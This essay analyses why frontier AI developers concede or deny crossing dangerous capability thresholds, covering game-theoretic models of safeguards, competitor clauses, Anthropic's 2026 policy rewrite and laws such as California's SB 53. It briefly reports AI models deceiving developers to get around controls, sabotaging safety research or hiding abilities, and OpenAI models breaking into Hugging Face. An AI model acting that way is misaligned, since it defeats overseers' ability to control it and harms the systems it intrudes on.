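Few companies need SL4 or SL5 protection for ordinary trade secrets, so more of the expense at those levels would result from the concession. That could change if models begin to do most AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get more value from using such models internally than from customers, and a competitor that stole one would gain research capacity as well as a product. A developer with such a model might want SL4 even without conceding the threshold.

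## Rivals who make no comparable concession

A developer that pays for classifiers, vetting and security competes with companies that may pay for none of them. A rival that has made no concession can offer customers fewer refusals and an earlier release, whether its model is less dangerous or it tested less carefully. If an unguarded model then causes a disaster, the careful developer may suffer too. Economists call this situation a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if they all used safeguards, yet each may do better by going without them.

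### A game with two developers

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two developers have models past the same capability threshold, and each chooses whether to adopt safeguards. Each earns 10 from its model, and safeguards cost 2. If only one developer adopts them, it loses 3 in sales to its rival. Each unguarded model does 4 of harm to both companies, perhaps through an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. A developer's payoffs are then:

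| | Rival adopts safeguards | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts safeguards | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 − 3 − 4 = 1 |
| Developer does not | 10 + 3 − 4 = 9 | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 |

If the rival adopts safeguards, the developer gets 9 without them and 8 with them. If the rival doesn't, the developer gets 2 without them and 1 with them. The developer does better without safeguards in both cases, and so does its rival. Both therefore skip them and get 2 each, although they would get 8 each if both adopted them.

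Sales matter a great deal to this result. By adopting safeguards, a developer avoids the 4 of harm that its own model would do to it, but it pays 2 and may lose sales. If s is the amount of sales that moves, adopting is better when

2 + s < 4

so s has to be below 2. If only 1 in sales moved, the developer would get 8 rather than 7 when its rival adopts, and 3 rather than 2 when its rival doesn't. Both companies would then adopt safeguards out of self-interest, without any agreement.

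Some dangers work differently. A terrorist group may need only one unguarded model, and a second would add nothing. Suppose that a single unguarded model does all the harm, 4 to each company, and that 1 in sales moves:

| | Rival adopts safeguards | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts safeguards | 8 | 3 |
| Developer does not | 7 | 6 |

In this case, the developer does best by matching its rival. If both have safeguards, neither gains by dropping them. If neither has them, a company that adopts them alone pays for them without protecting anyone. Both outcomes are stable, but the companies prefer the one in which both have safeguards.

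A developer that isn't sure what its rival will do has to weigh the two columns. If p is the chance that the rival adopts safeguards, adopting is better when

8p + 3(1 − p) > 7p + 6(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 0.75. Two companies that both want safeguards could therefore fail to adopt them because each is only 70 per cent confident in the other. Reliable evidence about the rival's safeguards would solve this problem. It wouldn't help in the first game, where a developer does better without safeguards even if it is certain that its rival has them.

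In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. In their model, teams take more risks when they care more about beating each other, and can also take more risks when they know how capable the other teams are. A concession gives rivals some of that knowledge, so it may be safer for companies to share evidence about their safeguards than about their models' abilities.

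Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the game. The first three are confidence that others will cooperate (p), a good result if everyone does (8), and a bad result if nobody does (2 in the first game). The other two are that a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by taking advantage of a cooperative rival. A smaller shift in sales reduces both that loss and that gain.

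### How many customers would leave

No published study seems to measure how many customers a developer lost by conceding a threshold, and the companies give no figure in their own statements. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI mentioned the competitive disadvantage of its September pause while arguing for shared rules that would keep cautious developers from being left behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Both had a reason to stress the sacrifice, OpenAI to win support for its proposal and Amodei to defend Anthropic's record.

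The indirect evidence suggests that filters alone would move few customers. Hugging Face did switch to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, after a refusal, but Bianco doubted that most organisations could have done the same. The customers who meet the most refusals are also a small group. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, 1 per cent of it from biologists, and half of them leave. It would lose

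$10 billion × 0.01 × 0.5 = $50 million

or half a per cent of its revenue.

A late release affects every customer who wants the best model. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short delay could let a rival take the lead. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose $1 billion if the delay drove away a tenth of its business for a year, though some customers would return when the delayed model came out.

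Customers also have less reason to leave if the alternative has similar restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first concessions within two months of each other in 2025, both over biological weapons, so a biologist who switched from one to the other that autumn would still have encountered safeguards. A company therefore probably risks few sales when its main rivals have conceded the same threshold and filters are enough, and many more when it alone has to hold back a model.

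### Clauses for lowering safeguards

Some developers have written rivals into their safety frameworks. A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, covering rival systems that reach its High or Critical thresholds. It can use the clause only if it:

- rigorously confirms that a rival has such a system without comparable safeguards
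- judges that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The criticism centred on a one-line version that included "we may adjust our requirements" but left out the conditions. The conditions make the clause much narrower, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the first two. The last condition doesn't set a minimum standard, because a company's safeguards could be poor and still be better than those of a very careless rival.

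OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this comparison affects the group's judgment. In principle, a careless rival could therefore influence what OpenAI considers safe enough without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change these rules.

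Anthropic's old policy also had a competitor clause, which grew broader. Williams and Freund trace it to a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would imminently pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could have relied on a forecast of a rival's actions.

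A framework can include the same reasoning without a formal clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the risk from a release is probably low if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

These provisions mostly affect what a developer does after it concedes, since some important thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices more than the tools of 2021 did, and the baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is a hypothetical world with only the AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 can't move a model back below either threshold, but it can give a developer an argument for doing less after conceding that its model has crossed one.

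### When matching a rival raises the risk

The argument for competitor clauses is that if dangerous help is already available elsewhere, one more source changes little. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds several problems with this argument. A company can't easily test a rival's model or be confident that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and if it is wrong, it may remove protections that were preventing harm.

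Even if the company is right, more people may gain access to an unguarded model. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon. Sixty know about the unguarded rival and can use it, while the rest know only the market leader's chatbot. If the leader drops its safeguards, the number who can get help rises from 60 to 100. The total stays at 60 only if everyone who would misuse the leader's model already has an equally good alternative. GovAI adds that accidents, such as bad medical advice, tend to increase with the number of users, so two careless companies will probably cause more of them than one.

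Safeguards can also weaken across the whole industry. One company's decision to drop them could trigger many other companies' clauses at once. Or standards could fall gradually, which GovAI compares to boiling a frog. If ten successive changes each raise the total risk by 5 per cent, every company can accurately call its own change small, but the total risk rises by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

Researchers disagree about what baseline to use when measuring a model's risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours measuring how much risk AI adds to dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. It also warns that if companies consider the models they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let developers compare a new model with existing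 ones, but not only with those. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so total risk could grow exponentially.

The problem is most serious with open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can do what a thief could do with stolen weights, and the developer can't recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past its defences.

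That framework proposes the strictest testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well behind. But a model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, some of which are open-weight. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first biology concessions in mid-2025, so a model a year behind them could have reached a similar level by mid-2026. That model might then get only the lighter checks, even though American developers would have put it behind classifiers.

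A closed developer's safeguards protect against misuse of the newest abilities during this lag, but once an equally capable open-weight model is available, a determined attacker can use that instead. A competitor clause that required OpenAI or any other developer to compare its model only with equally capable ones would therefore give little reason to relax safeguards on a model that is still well ahead.

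### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic went further than a competitor clause when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. In the old policy, it had publicly promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate protections. Readers took this to mean it would pause if it couldn't build those protections in time. The new version dropped that language. One reason was Karnofsky's complaint that the threat of a pause distorted risk assessment, but Anthropic mainly argued that it couldn't keep the world safe alone.

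The rewrite also removed the plan for ever stricter safety levels. Williams and Freund note that the old policy was supposed to specify protections two levels ahead, although Anthropic had never clearly defined the higher levels. The new policy covers only the next level. It turns some of the old requirements, including security against state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry.

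Anthropic also made a less noticed change to its thresholds for AI research. The first threshold had been a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the second was a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model crossed the first, Anthropic had to produce a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic left a single threshold, close to the old second one, and dropped the promise to produce that case. It can now have a model that replaces junior researchers without conceding anything under this part of the policy.

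The company also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to see them as unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In place of the old requirements, Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't have to meet. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most worrying ones it uses internally, and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. At least one outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

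The reports include a safeguard against the reasoning behind competitor clauses. Anthropic can still go ahead with a model that poses a significant risk in absolute terms, but it must acknowledge that risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's. If the industry's risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, must approve the decision.

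### The promises that depend on competitors

The new policy also sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer has a significant lead |
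| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

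"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research, so the first two promises don't apply to a model that is dangerous only in biology. They also give a company a reason not to concede that its model has crossed that threshold, because it would then have to delay if it were clearly ahead.

The second promise fits the game in which each developer should do what its rival does. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single company that is careless or keeps its safeguards secret would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

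Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strong protections, which the company could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker protections and adds more if competitors do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead. With perfect information about rivals, the two approaches might lead to much the same result. But when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, only the old policy requires the stronger protections.

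Anthropic clarified in April that it might also pause in other circumstances, and it now promises in its policy to "strongly consider" doing so. The company can be more careful than its rules require, but outsiders can't hold it to any specific action.

### Whether the argument justifies the change

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if one paused to build safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that the ambiguous test results made it harder to persuade them. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

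This argument is strong if a rival's unguarded model would cause the same harm anyway, but weaker if Anthropic's own model would add to the harm. In the first game, for example, a lone developer's safeguards still reduce the damage to each company by 4. The argument also depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which the company has an obvious interest in believing. And Anthropic was preparing for a situation that, according to the policy, "has not yet arisen".

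Events up to then had been more encouraging. Anthropic reported in the same announcement that it had introduced its stricter safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies had introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Rivals may have had other reasons for these measures, such as government pressure, but Anthropic's caution had not driven it out of the market.

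Anthropic warned that the next safeguards might cost far more, and some evidence supports this. Constantin reported that by August, OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold, had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. Anthropic's latest classifiers add roughly 1 per cent. The two systems do different jobs, but a company would be at a much greater disadvantage if it were the only one to adopt monitoring like OpenAI's. Anthropic kept the safeguards whose costs it had found reasonable and gave up promises about those it hadn't built, so its remark about reasonable costs doesn't contradict the rewrite. The remark does show that a developer can overestimate how much it needs its rivals to move first.

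Critics accused the company of breaking its word. The defence is that the competitor clause had always made the promise to pause conditional. But that clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave people the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. The criticism seems fair even if the company kept to the letter of its policy. A promise that reassures the public mainly because few people have read the exception is a weak commitment, and people who discover the exception later have good reason to examine the next promise more closely.

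Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They accept that the collective action problem is real and value the new reports, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They also think Anthropic could have committed to more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level, neither of which would have put it at much of a disadvantage to its rivals.

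Another objection is that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic itself reasons, the company should push harder for regulation. Amodei moved in that direction in November 2026, when he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and limit the pace of frontier AI. Such a law would also bind careless rivals, which no company's policy can do.

### Race to the bottom or race to the top

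In the first game, a race to the bottom, each company drops safeguards for fear of losing business to the other. Amodei calls that danger "very real" but believes that Anthropic can start a race to the top, in which careful companies use market pressure to make others more careful. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

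Suppose that, in the game, the only developer to adopt safeguards still loses 3 in sales but attracts skilled staff worth 1.5 to it from its rival. The net shift is then 1.5, which is below 2, so adopting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The developer can lose customers overall and still be better off adopting, as long as it makes up enough of the loss in other ways.

Amodei's evidence for this is his own experience, and he gives no figures on how many recruits or rivals changed their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the mechanism appealing but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If so, rivals may be overestimating how much recruits care about such practices.

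Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races at once, one on safety and one on capabilities. Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' safety standards, and admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers the standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safeguards don't justify the extra speed. The disagreement is partly about how much safety AI will need. If classifiers and good security are nearly enough, spreading them quickly could be worth some acceleration. If they aren't, a rival that copies both Anthropic's safeguards and its speed may leave everyone worse off.

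Amodei has since moved towards slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did, but left limits on the speed of progress to agreements between companies and governments. Two months later he revealed that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and said that no safety incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

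Anthropic's delay is good evidence that competition doesn't force a leading developer to go as fast as it can. But Anthropic chose to delay and for how long, and disclosed this only after making the decision. Rivals who might slow down if they could count on Anthropic to do the same know that it delayed once, but they have no promise that it will again.

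## Legal duties that follow from a developer's own finding

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than its reputation. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will do the same from January 2027. If a developer's framework promises safeguards for dangerous models, a developer that concedes its model is dangerous can now have a legal duty to apply them, which the state can enforce. The European Union also imposes duties on developers of powerful models, mostly based on how much computing power was used to train them.

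### Three kinds of trigger

A legal duty needs a trigger, some fact that brings it into force. AI laws use three kinds:

- A size trigger depends on a quantity such as the computing used to train a model or the developer's annual revenue.
- A finding trigger depends on what the developer concludes about the model, for example that its risk is unacceptable.
- A framework trigger makes the developer's published policy binding, so a finding brings in whatever safeguards that policy promised.

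A developer can't avoid a size trigger by concluding that its model is less dangerous, but finding triggers and framework triggers both give it a legal reason to prefer that conclusion. Lawmakers or regulators set the consequences of a finding trigger, while the developer sets those of a framework trigger and can choose to promise less.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computing as posing systemic risk.

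A below-threshold finding has some legal value because a developer can use it to try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The finding probably has little value for a leading company, because the presumption concerns abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model could be among the best in the world but useless to someone making a biological weapon.

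Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. The duties began in August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter attaches duties to findings. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on that chapter, the developer defines tiers of dangerous capability for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It states which safeguards each tier needs, and at least one tier must lie beyond what its current models can do. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the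 risk acceptable.

A milder finding can also save the developer work. In METR's draft, the developer repeats its full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months and gives independent evaluators access to the model. The developer can skip both if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable existing model. The strict security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the tiers or their safeguards, so a good deal still depends on how the developer defines them.

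### California

California's SB 53, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier developers, which it defines by training compute. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

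The most important duty under California's SB 53 is to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the safeguards they trigger, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased weights. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should lie or what safeguards it should trigger. Suppose a company promises in its framework to vet every customer of any model it finds able to help novices make a weapon. Once it makes that finding about a model, California law requires it to vet that model's customers. Another company with an equally dangerous model might have no such duty, because it never made the promise.

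Some duties apply whatever the company finds. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public can't obtain these regular summaries through records requests, so the company can tell the state about a danger without announcing it to customers and rivals.

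The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Crossing a capability threshold is not an incident in itself. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore can't exclude a danger by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, although rivals' models do matter to some extent under competitor clauses.

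Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies whether a company breaks its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance or its models' catastrophic risk. However, the ban on misleading statements excludes those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### New York

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the Act with California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

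The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same computing and revenue figures as SB 53 and also makes the framework binding. It is stricter about the framework's contents, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, where California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

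A first violation of New York's RAISE Act can cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and the largest developers will fund it. The office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. A finding with modest consequences in January could therefore have larger ones later without another vote of the legislature.

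### The federal testing framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to models based on their ability as judged by the government, so it doesn't fit any of the three kinds of trigger. The order requires officials to develop a classified test of models' skill in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

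The developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order sets no penalty for refusing and states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The developer's own finding has no formal effect, though it may influence whether the company approaches the government.

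Outsiders can't check how this works in practice. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the attack tests secret but publish a simpler screening rule, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

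Participation may also be less voluntary than the order implies. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and the government has other powers, such as export controls, over companies that are not.

Congress could still replace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

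The rules in December 2026 compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Mainly developers with a model over 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Same figures, for models developed or used at least partly in New York | Developers that volunteer; the NSA director decides which models count |
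| What a threshold finding changes | Safeguards under the developer's own tiers; whether it may go ahead | Makes the framework's promised safeguards a legal duty | Same as California | Nothing formally |
| Main deadlines | Notify within two weeks | Report incidents within 15 days; publish framework changes within 30 | Report incidents within 72 hours; publish framework changes within 30 days | Up to 30 days' government access before release to partners |
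| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | June 2026; framework finalised in August |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over SB 53 arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. The model had passed all three of the company's tests: professional hacking challenges, attacks on flawed web applications, and a multi-step attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it had no definitive evidence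 that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that the release broke California law. OpenAI's framework tied a High cybersecurity rating to safeguards against the model deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

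OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it was confident it had complied.

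Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led public benchmarks for independent work. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

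OpenAI itself supplied much of the evidence against it. In the system card, the company explained that it monitored internal use by reviewing the model's activity only after the fact, and that this wasn't adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the disputed requirement did apply, OpenAI had already admitted that one of its main measures fell short.

OpenAI's concession made it easier to accuse the company of omitting High-level safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex than from the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models performed equally well on the hacking challenges, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent on the web-application test, against 90 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating, so critics would first have had to show that this judgement was wrong. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they only had to compare the system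 card with the framework.

Conceding a threshold as a precaution may therefore expose a developer to nearly as much legal risk as conceding it firmly. OpenAI could perhaps have argued that treating a model as High is different from finding that it is High, but in its published reply it relied on the model's lack of autonomy.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Several experts told Fortune that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to pause development (Nolan, 2026). The company didn't answer questions about the level and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

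Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical. He also argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, the condition OpenAI had cited as missing in February. But he acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute, because it refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones in the breach might not have been severe enough. Without a finding from OpenAI, its critics had to establish what the models could do before they could accuse it of breaking a promise.

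### Whether these laws punish candour

A developer that concedes its model has reached a threshold makes it easier for an Attorney General to show that the developer owed certain safeguards. The usual reply is that the developer will break the law only if it then fails to provide them. California also penalises a company that misleads the public about its models or doesn't run the tests its framework promises. Johnston described the standard in California's SB 53 as very low, because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

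That reply is right about what the law forbids, but a violation is harder to prove after a false denial than after a concession. After a concession, the Attorney General has to show that the framework required a safeguard and that the company didn't provide it. After a false denial, the Attorney General has to show that the company's statement was materially misleading and that it was either unreasonable or made in bad faith. When test results are ambiguous, a denial by a sincere, optimistic tester may well be reasonable.

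The exact wording of a developer's framework could determine whether an honest mistake about a model violates SB 53. A developer that promises safeguards for any model with a dangerous ability could break that promise by concluding in good faith that a model lacks the ability when it has it. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, and the law has no similar exception for breaking a framework. The same mistake would not break a framework that promises safeguards only for models the developer determines to have the ability.

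The earlier model with invented numbers can show which way a fine pushes a developer. There, conceding had a net cost C of $200 million, an exposed denial cost the developer L, or $2 billion, and the chance q of exposure was one in five. Now add a possible fine F. Let a be the chance that a developer which concedes is fined for a missing safeguard, and g the chance that an exposed denial also leads to a fine. If p is the chance that the model is past the threshold, the developer concedes when

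C + a × F < p × q × (L + g × F)

Compared with having no fine, this makes conceding more attractive when

a < g × C / L

F doesn't appear in the second line, so a larger fine strengthens the effect without changing its direction. With these figures, C / L is 0.1. If every exposed denial led to a fine, the law would favour candour as long as a developer that conceded had less than a 10 per cent chance of being fined. If only a quarter of them led to a fine, that chance would have to be below 2.5 per cent.

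The size of the fine determines whether any of this matters:

| Fine | Chance of a fine after conceding | Chance of a fine after an exposed denial | Developer concedes when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 |
| $1 million | 20% | 25% | 0.50 |
| $300 million | 2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| $300 million | 20% | 25% | 0.63 |

A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation in California, makes almost no difference to whether a developer concedes. A fine of $300 million, which is 3 per cent of $10 billion in turnover, could noticeably push it towards either conceding or denying. The developer can greatly reduce its risk of being fined after conceding by finishing its safeguards first. These laws are therefore hardest on an honest developer whose safeguards aren't ready, which already has the strongest incentive to deny.

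California's whistleblower protections may encourage candour more than its fines do. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many of the people who test models. A company can't stop these employees from telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a serious danger or a breach of SB 53, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. If these rules doubled the chance of exposure from one in five to two in five, then with no fine the developer would concede once p passed 0.25 instead of 0.50.

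A developer can also break the law by failing to test for a danger. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher on behalf of the Midas Project, gives an example from Google. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini models, and its score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". It first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then said that it had also conducted additional ones. A company that skipped tests required by its framework would break SB 53 even without making any finding.

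### Writing a framework that is hard to break

A company worried about this legal exposure can change its framework without changing its finding. SB 53 allows it to weaken a promise in the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can also avoid making precise promises from the start.

METR's sample policy contains a precise commitment. It defines a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must reach RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) before it develops such a model, and must check customers' identities before letting them use its advanced hacking abilities. If a model solved 55 per cent of those challenges while the company's security was still at SL2, anyone with the results could see the breach. If the company had instead promised to "consider appropriate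 security measures" for models posing "severe" cyber risk, the Attorney General would have to argue about what "consider", "appropriate" and "severe" meant before getting to the facts.

Most existing frameworks are closer to the vague version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

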